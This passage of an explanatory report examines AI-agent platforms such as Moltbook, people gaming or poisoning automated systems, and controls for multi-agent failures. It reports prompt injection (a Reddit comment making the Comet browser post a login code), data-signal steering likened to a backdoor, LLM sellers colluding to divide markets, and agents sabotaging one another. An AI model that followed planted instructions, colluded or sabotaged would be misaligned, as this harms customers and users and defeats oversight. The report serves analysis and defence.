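Creating an identity took almost no effort on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. It looked like Reddit, but only agents were supposed to post, while people watched. Agents typically ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks from its owner's computer. The owner described the agent's personality in a text file, added Moltbook's instructions, and confirmed ownership with a post on X. A timer called a *heartbeat* then prompted the agent at intervals to read the forum and perhaps post.

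Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, and declaring humanity obsolete. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the forum's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Nothing stopped one person from registering millions of agents. The database also contained every agent's secret access key, so a visitor could post as any of them. The researchers also edited an existing post.

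Moltbook closed the database within hours, but people could still post as agents. The site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI, and an owner could use their agent's key to post text typed by hand.

The ratio of 88 to 1 doesn't mean that each active owner ran 88 agents. *MoltGraph* (2026) found 2,328 agents linked to the X account of Moltbook's founder, who used them for maintenance and testing, and no more than four linked to any other account. Most registered agents probably never posted. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found only 6,159 that posted or commented in the first three and a half days. But X accounts are easy to create, so counting agents per account can miss a person who uses many accounts. In one sample, 31 per cent of the owners' accounts had no followers, and one group of 167 agents had names beginning with "coalition_node".

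### Telling people from agents by the clock

That sample comes from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the best-known attempt to find out how much of the activity was autonomous. Li reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat would post at fairly even intervals, while a person might prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore used the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean.

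For example, if the intervals are 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, the mean is 4, the sample standard deviation is about 0.8 and the result is 0.2. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the mean is still 4 but the standard deviation is 6, so the result is 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and treated the rest as unclear.

The data covered 14 days, with 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Li's method needs at least five posts from an agent, and only 9,838 agents had that many. Of these, Li classified 15.3 per cent as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as unclear. The human-influenced group therefore makes up just under 10 per cent of all the agents in the data.

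Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted attention and compared how common each theme was before and after the site's shutdown in early February.

| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts | Decline after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
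| Hostility to humanity | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Agents talking about "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li also found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. These made up 32 per cent of the comments collected up to that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and Li concludes that one person controlled all four.

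Such close timing is good evidence of coordination, although the comments were more varied than a typical account's, which Li concedes is evidence against a single operator. The 32 per cent figure is less certain, because Li puts the site's total comments over the 14 days at 3.86 million, and the 131,399 are only 3.4 per cent of that. The four accounts' share later fell to 0.5 per cent, but by then Li was collecting mainly busy discussions, and these accounts had favoured posts with few upvotes.

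### Does irregular timing reveal a person?

An agent can post irregularly without any prompting. If it wakes every four hours but posts only a quarter of the time, at random, its coefficient of variation is the square root of 0.75, or 0.87, which Li would class as unclear. It would have to post more than three quarters of the times it woke to count as autonomous. If an agent posts every half hour for eight hours and then stops for 16 because its owner has closed the laptop, its coefficient is about 2.6, well inside the human-influenced range. Li acknowledges that a person could also schedule prewritten posts every four hours and pass for an autonomous agent.

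*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of the first kind of error. Of the 100 most active agents still posting in early March, 99 had irregular timing, but their typical gaps of less than four minutes point to automation. These figures don't directly refute Li's method, because they include comments and Li used only posts. A person can also control automated activity, as probably happened with the four accounts. Their very precise timing suggested a human operator, whereas in Li's main test precise timing suggests there wasn't one.

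Li checked the timing classes against the content of the posts, looking for signs of human involvement such as advertising and phrases that suggest a finished assignment. These signs had almost no relation to the timing classes. Li attributes this to timing and content capturing different kinds of human influence. That is possible, but it means the content can't confirm the classification.

The main check is therefore the shutdown, which Li treats as a natural experiment. The site reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, far more than their usual share. Li takes this to confirm that people were running those agents. But autonomous agents also needed their owners to log them in again, so the order of return may only show which owners were paying attention.

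Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February, and attributes this to heartbeat agents resuming first because they needed no manual work. That explanation contradicts the account of the login reset. Li also describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the stated start and end are almost 68 hours apart, and the data include comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Zerhoudi and colleagues record a surge of activity around that day.

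The six themes add little to the case. Only four of their first authors had enough posts for Li to classify their timing, and a random draw of four classified agents would include no autonomous ones 51 per cent of the time. The search for the first author was also crude, because a post containing the word "existence" counted as about consciousness. The earliest match discussed error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience, and Li doesn't show that later posts grew out of it. All six themes became less common after the shutdown, but that could be because the novelty had worn off or newcomers had other interests.

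Li finished the study in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that it may contain errors. There is better evidence that people staged some of the viral posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work Li cites, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. His findings don't establish Li's broader claim that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven.

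### What other studies found

Most other researchers have been more cautious about who wrote the posts. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, make no claims about authorship because public records don't show whether activity came from human prompting or from the agent itself. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its conclusions to the text itself for a similar reason.

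These studies can measure how little the accounts conversed. Price and colleagues, like Li, found that when one account commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1 per cent of the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Holtz found 19.7 per cent, but that study also counted replies to comments and covered only the first few days. Holtz also found that 34.1 per cent of messages were exact copies of others. Some repeated a single phrase over and over, which could be spam or a language model stuck in a loop.

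At a larger scale, the forum looked more human. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and found familiar patterns, such as a few accounts producing much of the activity and interest in a post fading with time. But Holtz points out that many networks without any real social life have similar overall patterns, so the patterns are little help in identifying who or what is posting.

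*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the agents' owners, from interviews with 11 of them and a survey of 53. In the survey, 94 per cent had changed their agent's setup and 72 per cent had given it a persona or material of their own. One owner noticed that his agent, which wrote about the cost of food, kept responding to the same things, so he widened its subject to finance. Another used his agent for promotion and didn't much care what it posted, as long as it earned points and nobody flagged it as spam.

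In both cases a person set the direction and the agent wrote the posts, which fits neither of Li's two main classes well. The sample probably leaves out people who faked posts by hand, the group of most interest here, because they have little reason to talk to researchers. Lai and colleagues also note that Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post.

The study also measured how much the posts varied, on a scale where 0 means identical text and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Posts by the same agent within a week averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for posts by the same Reddit user. The agents' posts became more alike over their first four weeks, while the Reddit users' didn't. This suggests that language models wrote most of the text from these long-running accounts, but it doesn't show whether anyone told the models what to write. The study also kept only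 accounts that posted on a fairly regular schedule, which may have excluded people who typed their own posts.

### Two opposite mistakes

Moltbook kept growing after 6 February, although Li wrote that it had largely wound down by then. By 7 June its own counter showed 3.3 million posts and 17.9 million comments, and the site was still online in September. However, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 per cent of agents with at least five posts or comments were no longer active by early March.

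Moltbook also introduced a check meant to verify that posters were agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people got past it to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for agents to read. With any such check, a person can have an AI answer the test and then write the post themselves. A newer forum for agents doesn't try to keep people out. Rheingold (2026) quotes the message to human visitors on its front page: "nothing at the door stops you from posting by hand".

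It is easy to mistake human acts for emergent machine behaviour on platforms like these, and some people have a financial reason to encourage the mistake. Li reports that one cryptocurrency rose by 1,800 per cent on the idea that the agents were sentient. When agents follow the platform's instructions, they can also appear to have made a collective decision. Moltbook's agents regularly fetched a checklist from the site, and when the site redesigned it in March, the number of daily posts halved. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in that checklist.

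The opposite mistake is to dismiss real machine behaviour as a hoax. Anthropic's coding agents sabotaged one another without anyone telling them to, but someone who learned that people had probably staged the hostile manifestos might conclude that agents never turn hostile by themselves. Either mistake can also help someone avoid blame. An owner whose agent does harm can claim that it acted alone, while the model's developer can blame the owner's instructions.

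Anthropic could rule out a human saboteur because its researchers had written the instructions and observed the agents throughout. On Moltbook, the posts are public but the prompts behind them are on the owners' computers.

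## Users who game or protest against automated systems

People can also influence automated systems without posing as anyone else, by changing what they do when they know a program is scoring them, setting their pay or learning from them. Some want a better result for themselves, while others want to change the system or embarrass its owner. Either way, they can affect people and services that aren't involved.

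### An attic full of unread books

Children tend to do better at school if their parents own more books. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) imagine a school that admits students on this basis, and parents who respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads. They call this *gaming*, which means gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules.

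In this model, an organisation first publishes a *classifier*, a rule that accepts or rejects people. Each person then changes their data if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes. The organisation wants its decisions to be right about people as they were before they changed their data.

Suppose students from homes with at least 100 books do well and the rest don't, so the school admits anyone whose home has that many. A book costs $5, and a place at the school is worth $200 to every family. A family will buy up to 39 books, which cost $195, but not 40. Families that own 61 to 99 books buy enough to reach 100, and their children get in without being any better prepared.

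The school can respond by raising the threshold to 139. A family with 100 books will buy 39 more, but a family with 99 will not buy 40, so the school again admits exactly the students it wanted. But qualified families with fewer than 139 books now have to spend up to $195 on books they don't need. Researchers call this cost to qualified people the *social burden*. Any other service that counts books, such as a scholarship fund, will also get misleading figures, although no family was trying to influence it.

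The higher threshold works only if everyone games the system. If half the families refuse to, a threshold of 139 shuts out qualified students whose parents didn't buy books, while a threshold of 100 lets in unqualified students whose parents did. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that if some people don't respond strategically, there may be no stable rule for the organisation to reach by retraining.

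Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method of finding a nearly optimal rule when costs are as simple as the price of books. They prove that finding one is *NP-hard* for more complicated costs, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also computationally hard to find a rule that is only the best among similar rules.

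Organisations often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Secrecy also keeps honest applicants from learning why they failed.

### How a small group can steer a model

A single user can rarely change a model that learns from millions of people, but a group sometimes can. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups whose members agree to alter their own data in the same way. For example, freelancers might all add an unusual character to their résumés and list themselves as web developers, so that the platform's model learns to link the character with that skill. The model should then label any later résumé containing the character as a web developer's.

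If the model is the best possible classifier for the data it receives, the group's success rate has a guaranteed minimum:

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

*S*(α) is the probability that the model gives the group's chosen label to a randomly drawn person's data after the signal is added to it. α is the group's share of all users. ξ (xi) is the probability that an ordinary user's data already looks like data with the signal, so a rare signal has a small ξ.

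Suppose the group makes up 1 per cent of users, and one ordinary résumé in a thousand contains the character. The guarantee is then 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90 per cent. Among 10,000 résumés, 100 would come from the group and about 10 others would contain the character by chance, so most résumés with the character would carry the group's label. If one ordinary résumé in a hundred contained it, the guarantee would drop to 1 per cent.

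The full bound also depends on how strongly ordinary data favours another label and how far the model falls short of the best classifier. A less accurate model weakens the guarantee. Hardt and colleagues corrected the formula for this effect in 2024.

They tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers, 25,000 for training and the rest for testing. A small language model tagged each résumé with up to ten computing skills. In more than 2,000 training runs, the simulated group inserted a rare dash after every 20 words. When the group also changed the skill labels, it controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 résumés, well under 0.5 per cent of the training data.

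Real freelancers may be unable to change the labels. When the group could add the dash only to résumés that already had the target skill, it had to alter about 10 per cent of those résumés, or 1 to 5 per cent of the whole dataset, to make the model include the skill among its tags. Even then, the model did not reliably rank the skill first. Longer training made the model easier to steer, which fits the theory.

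Technically, this is the same trick as the backdoor that needed 250 poisoned documents. The difference lies in who does it and why.

Hardt and colleagues also asked when people would join. Suppose joining imposes a burden *c*, members get a benefit equal to the success rate *S*, and outsiders get a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if *S* is greater than *c*/(1 − γ). With a burden of 0.1 and outsiders getting half the benefit, the success rate has to exceed 20 per cent. If outsiders get 90 per cent of the benefit, it would have to exceed 100 per cent, so nobody who cared only about their own gain would join.

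### When two groups act at once

Groups can also spoil each other's plans without knowing it. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each with its own signal and target label. In some cases, groups that succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time alone succeeded only about 25 per cent of the time when both acted. In a second experiment, groups tried to promote or demote films by changing their ratings. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

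Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the bound to any number of groups. For an optimal classifier, each group's guarantee falls by a further

overlap × (combined share of groups with other targets) ÷ (the group's own share)

The overlap is an upper limit on how often another group's altered data contains this group's signal. Suppose two groups each make up 1 per cent of users, want different labels and have an overlap of 0.5. Each group's guarantee falls by 50 percentage points. If one group is twice as large, the smaller one has no guarantee. If both want the same label, this reduction disappears.

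Groups that don't know about each other can't plan their signals to avoid overlap. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives guarantees that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. It also cites a finding that *differentially private* training, which protects each user's privacy by limiting the influence of any one person's data, can hinder collective action.

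### Drivers who log off together

Drivers have used a simpler form of coordination to exploit *surge pricing*, in which ride-hailing apps raise fares when there are too few drivers. In May 2019, *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, by the local television station WJLA, reported that the 120 to 150 Uber and Lyft drivers waiting in a parking lot at the airport, near Washington, turned off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. The apps raised fares because they found no available drivers, and the drivers then logged back on.

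*Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) reports that, according to one driver, drivers coordinated to manipulate surge pricing five minutes before a flight landed, and the surge was $10, $12 or sometimes $19. These figures come from the drivers, and a landing flight might have raised fares somewhat anyway. Lyft said that drivers who tampered with surge pricing could lose access to the app.

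The drivers complained that the companies took 35 to 40 per cent of the fare, but The Points Guy's *Here's Why Uber and Lyft Drivers Are Purposely Surging Prices* points out that passengers paid the higher fares. Comparing the two apps would not have helped a passenger much, because the drivers turned both off. Surge pricing is meant to attract more drivers, so some may have driven to the airport for a shortage that ended before they arrived. Each company's pricing program responded correctly to the number of drivers shown as available in its app.

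### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 second-hand phones through Berlin. Google Maps estimates traffic from the number and speed of the phones on a street, so it treated the cart as a long line of slow cars and turned the street from green to red on the map. Each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). No jam appeared when the cart stopped.

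Some journalists initially wondered whether the video was fake, but Weckert confirmed in a later interview that it was real. He had carried out what the previous section called a Sybil attack, posing as 99 drivers while on foot.

Digital Trends reports that Maps sent drivers down other streets to avoid the jam. Those drivers may have lost time, and traffic on the other streets may have increased, though none of the reports gives measurements of either effect. If enough cars had changed route, competing navigation apps would have recorded real congestion on those streets and sent their users elsewhere. Because that data would have been accurate, the apps' operators would have had no reason to suspect that a handcart was involved.

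### Altered images and traps for crawlers

Many artists object to developers training image generators on their work without permission. In 2023 researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a program that makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. In 2024 they released Nightshade, which alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns false links between words and images. A request for a dog can then produce a cat.

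Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and their colleagues found that about 100 images altered with Nightshade could corrupt how one widely used image generator responded to a single prompt. So few were enough because, although a model may train on billions of images, relatively few of them show any one subject. The damage also spread to related prompts. However, in 2025 another team presented LightShed, which detects and removes Nightshade's changes, so artists can't rely on this protection lasting.

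Glaze mainly affects people who want to imitate the artist, while Nightshade can affect anyone who asks the model for the poisoned subject, even if they have never heard of the artist. Nightshade can also affect every developer who collects the image, including those who usually respect artists' wishes.

Some website owners set traps for the crawlers that overload their servers. Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, slowly feeds crawlers an endless maze of linked pages and can fill the pages with nonsense. Its creator warned that it also traps search engines' crawlers, so a site that uses it may disappear from search results, making it harder for readers to find.

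The internet company Cloudflare introduced a more selective trap two months later, aimed at crawlers that ignore a site's instructions. It wastes their time by leading them through AI-generated pages, which present real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation.

### People who think they are training an AI

People may change their behaviour even when they gain nothing from it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, which offered them between $1 and $6. Half the proposals supposedly came from an AI and half from other people.

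In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would encounter in a later session, and 103 people heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less. Self-interest could explain this, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later.

The second experiment therefore added a group whose AI would play only against other people. This group also rejected unfair offers more often than the control group, and about as often as people training an AI for themselves. It made no clear difference whether an offer came from a person or an AI.

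Participants gave up very little by rejecting an offer. They received 5 per cent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise, or about 0.6 cents on average. People might be less generous with a month's pay at stake.

In five studies, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that people changed their behavior when their choices were used to train an AI. The change persisted after participants learned that their choices no longer trained it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Kool warns in the same article that participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future, and that the situation may simply have brought out their dislike of unfair offers.

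A follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, fits that explanation. This time the AI would learn how to respond to proposals, including the participants' own. Participants rejected unfair offers, although a calculating player would have accepted them, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers.

These results fit poorly with models like the one with the books, which assume that people weigh costs and benefits exactly. They also mean developers can't treat data from people who know they are training an AI as a record of how those people normally behave. People can have motives other than fairness for changing what an AI learns. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

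### Attack, bargaining or self-defence?

Researchers disagree about whether users who game or protest against automated systems are subverting them or participating in them legitimately. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) calls a group that pools its data and agrees on a strategy a "cartel". Hardt and colleagues, who study nearly the same behaviour, call their approach "decidedly not adversarial".

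One argument for calling it an attack is that it harms everyone who relies on the shared data. A traffic map is useful because most phones on it are where they seem to be. Someone who falsifies the data gets all of the benefit, while everyone who uses the map shares the loss, as in overfishing. A second objection is that a small group could change a model for everyone without asking the rest, and the résumé experiment shows that less than 1 per cent of users would be enough. A company with fake accounts can use the same method as underpaid workers, and the platform may be unable to tell them apart.

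Defenders reply that the owner of the platform also changes the model without asking anyone. Uber's drivers don't vote on its pricing rules, and one driver who logs off in protest has no effect on them. Hardt and colleagues say that the conflict arises because the company and its users want different things, and that users may legitimately pursue their interests by coordinating what they share. Other researchers compare withholding data to a strike, which many countries protect as a right even though it inconveniences customers.

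Both arguments are sound, but they fit different cases, partly because some tactics involve deception and others don't. A driver who has logged off really is unavailable, just as Sarao's sell orders were real orders, but in both cases a hidden plan to reverse course created a false impression. *Uber and Lyft drivers stage nationwide strike for right to unionize* (Davalos, 2021) reports that in July 2021, Uber and Lyft drivers in several US cities logged off for a day, having announced it in advance and asked passengers to do the same. That put pressure on the companies without misleading anyone about why there were fewer cars.

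Who bears the harm also matters. An artist who uses Glaze mostly affects people who copy the artist's style. In the résumé experiment, the model gave the label to any résumé with the dash, regardless of the owner's skills. On a real platform, clients could end up hiring unqualified people, and freelancers outside the group could lose work. But the same theory also covers groups that teach a model to ignore information such as a sensitive demographic feature, which could help people who never joined.

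Whether users have other remedies is harder to judge. Weckert could have criticised Google Maps in an essay, but far fewer people would have noticed. Artists can ask developers not to use their work, but crawlers can still collect it, and a lawsuit can take years. In the United States, employees can bargain collectively, while independent contractors who agree on prices may be breaking competition law. When drivers legally classed as contractors raise fares together, they therefore have a weaker claim to be bargaining, but they also have fewer lawful ways to bargain. The strikers of 2021 were asking for the right to unionise.

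## What can prevent or contain these failures, and who can act

Uber and Lyft could have changed the pricing rules that their drivers exploited, because each company ran its own app. When a failure involves services from many organisations, often nobody has that power. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts remedies by who can apply them. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the study for the Australian government.

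Under what Reid and colleagues call *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent and can read all their messages, change their permissions and switch them off. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do on a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because both countries' regulators follow the same international framework. In *open environments*, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and no authority covers them all.

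| | One organisation runs every agent | Several organisations share rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting use of a resource | It sets limits for all agents | The platform enforces agreed quotas | Each organisation can limit only its own agents |
| Knowing who is acting | Its own account system | A shared identity system | Voluntary standards, with no widely trusted issuer |
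| Testing | It tests the whole system | Members test their agents together | Each organisation tests against imitation strangers |
| Stopping a failure | It switches the agents off | The platform pauses activity | No one can stop every service involved |

An organisation's situation depends on where it chooses to use its agents, whatever their abilities. Other people have more of the control in each column further to the right. In the last column, a company can vet its own agents thoroughly and still be harmed when someone tampers with a public tool they rely on. Reid and colleagues advise such a company to treat every stranger as possibly hostile and to restrict its agents to narrow tasks if it can. Their study leaves out people who break rules they have agreed to, so it covers honest mistakes better than manipulation by participants.

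### What a single organisation can do

The simplest control is a limit on how often an agent may act or how much it may spend, which reduces contention and slows feedback loops. An agent allowed one request a second, for instance, could not have sent 30 a second to Anthropic's job queue. But a limit also delays legitimate bursts of work, and Reid and colleagues note that the right threshold is hard to find.

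An organisation that limits its own agents does little to protect a shared resource if others don't do the same, because less careful competitors take whatever is left. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues simulated groups of language-model agents that shared a resource, such as a fishery, and had to avoid using it up. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that the groups failed in 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario.

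The owner of a shared resource can prevent overload more reliably by dividing its capacity equally among active clients than by giving each client a fixed limit. Suppose a website can answer 1,000 requests a second and has 300 active clients. A fixed limit of 10 requests a second per client would let through up to 3,000, while an equal share would allow each client about 3. But if one operator posed as 200 of the 300 clients, it would get two thirds of the capacity.

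A developer can guard against planted instructions by treating all outside content as untrusted. The system CaMeL plans an agent's actions from the user's request alone, so text on a web page can't add a step such as emailing a password. This protection is provable, but CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for a system without the defence.

The programmer Simon Willison says an agent becomes dangerous when it can see private data, read untrusted content and send information out, so its developer should remove one of the three abilities. The Comet browser could do all three when a Reddit comment made it post a user's login code. A browser agent that couldn't read email or post comments would have been safe from that attack, but also less useful.

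Defences between agents can also help. In a six-agent system that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite, signing messages and cleaning them at each handover cut the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. None of these defences stops false claims, such as Thomas Germain's made-up hot dog contest.

An organisation can also use different models for different jobs, so that one flaw doesn't affect everything. This only partly protects against monoculture, because models from different companies share many errors. It may also mean using a less accurate model for some jobs. The organisation usually can't find out which models other companies' agents run on, so it can't tell how varied the market is.

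### Pausing a market

A platform's owner can install a *circuit breaker*, which pauses activity when some measure crosses a limit. The pause interrupts feedback loops in which each trade triggers the next, and it gives people time to investigate. Prices steadied after a five-second pause during the flash crash, although one case can't show that they would otherwise have kept falling.

US exchanges now pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, as it did on four days in March 2020. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Critics argued that investors had sold faster as the limit approached because they feared being unable to sell.

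Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds of circuit breakers that protect shared resources, so that agents can't exploit them. But agents may discover a hidden threshold by trial and error, and a business that loses money when a breaker pauses activity will find it harder to challenge a secret rule.

They also suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting trade. A delay slows a runaway loop, but it can make other loops swing more widely, as with the queue managed using old figures. Suppose thousands of shopping agents switch their users to the cheapest insurer, which then raises its price. If each switch takes a day to go through, customers will keep arriving after the price has risen, and the insurer may overreact.

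No circuit breaker covers several platforms at once. If a failure spread through many marketplaces and software registries, their owners would have to stop it together. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting everyone's business.

### Published rules and penalties

A platform can also penalise services whose behaviour harms customers. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI*, using a *Cournot market*, where sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They based it on the market in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, where two sellers could each make two products. In the version relevant here, each seller had a cost advantage in a different product.

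In that earlier market, each product's price was 100 minus half its total output. A unit cost the cheaper producer 40 to make and the other producer 50. If the two compete, the cheaper producer of each product makes about 46.7 units and the other about 26.7, at a price of about 63.3. Each seller then earns about 1,444 from both products together. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each seller about 356 more a round, and customers pay about a tenth more.

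A penalty removes this advantage if its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it is at least 356. The lowest fine in the study was 35 per cent of a round's profit, which would be 630 here. That fine would deter a seller who saw at least a 57 per cent chance of paying it.

The researchers compared a market without rules, one where the agents' instructions banned collusion, and one with published rules and penalties. In the third, a program compared the sellers' output with fixed thresholds. It issued warnings, then fines of up to a full round's profit, and occasionally suspensions. They ran each version 90 times. The collusion score, from 0 to 4, measured how far the sellers had divided the market compared with normal competition.

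| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of agents running on GPT-5 Mini scored worse with it. Pairing different models didn't help either. Without rules, pairs of different models averaged 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model.

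The program penalised the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. Sellers that learned to avoid those patterns would look competitive even if they had found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds. The program also intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the threat of penalties alone was seldom enough.

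### Blocking harmful actions

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared penalties with software that blocks an action before it takes effect. Ten agents, all running on xAI's Grok, could work, talk and vote in a simulated town, but they could also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In most versions, the software recorded every action with a digital signature.

In one study, with five runs of each version, the agents committed 191 crimes when nobody enforced the rules, 267 when witnesses could get an offender penalised, 260 when the signed record served as proof, and none when the software blocked crimes. The study was a poor test of penalties because agents had to go to a police station to report a crime, and few did.

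In the next study, they could report crimes from anywhere. The signed record then proved 92 per cent of reports, while witnesses proved 42 per cent, and there were 118 crimes instead of 154. But the agent responsible for most of the crime usually carried on. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

That agent's profile told it to create conflict, and it reasoned that a report was more conflict. The Cournot sellers had instructions to make money, and a fine took money away from them. This suggests that a penalty works only if it works against the agent's goal, which a platform often doesn't know.

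In the final study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform and cheated. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports about others. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes. It upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed, but all 55 of its own false reports. In another version, every organisation kept its own copy of the record, and the other two organisations had to approve each action. The same cheating then led to no crimes and no false convictions.

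These results follow largely from the design, since software that rejects every command to punch will always prevent punches. The software can't detect lies in permitted messages, so it would do little to stop planted content. The agents had no way to attack the record itself, and only one organisation cheated. Because everyone must approve, one hostile or faulty organisation could also block the others' legitimate work. Two of the three researchers designed the record system, although they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data.

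Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that enforced rules control agents better than written requests do, at least in a closed setting. The simulated agents couldn't leave, return under a new name or act where nobody was recording them. A marketplace is fairly similar, because its owner can see the transactions and exclude sellers, but the open internet is much less so. The results can therefore help a marketplace owner choose between a written ban and fines, though they provide little evidence about whether such rules could work across unrelated websites.

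### Testing together and reporting failures

Companies can also test their agents together before customers depend on them. This directly addresses failures that arise when separately built agents interact, and the repair of the doorway deadlock in the gridworld experiments supports the idea.

The number of joint tests rises quickly with the number of companies. Ten companies with one agent each can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. Agents don't behave the same way every time, so if each group needs 20 runs, testing them all takes 20,260 runs. When one company updates its agent, the 511 groups that include it need testing again. In practice, testers have to choose the groups whose agents are most likely to interact, and companies may have to show competitors how their agents behave. Where joint testing is impossible, Reid and colleagues suggest testing against imitations of other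 companies' agents, though the results depend on how accurately testers guess those agents' behavior.

Incident reporting helps with failures that testing misses. Each operator may see only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request, but several reports together would reveal a pattern. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases mostly record harm that has already become public, and that companies have reasons to keep quiet about the rest. A report can damage a company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits or show attackers a weakness. One solution is confidential reporting, as in aviation. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US pilots since 1976, and pilots who report get some protection from penalties. No similar system exists for the subtle failures that companies discover in their own agents.

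### Knowing who sent what

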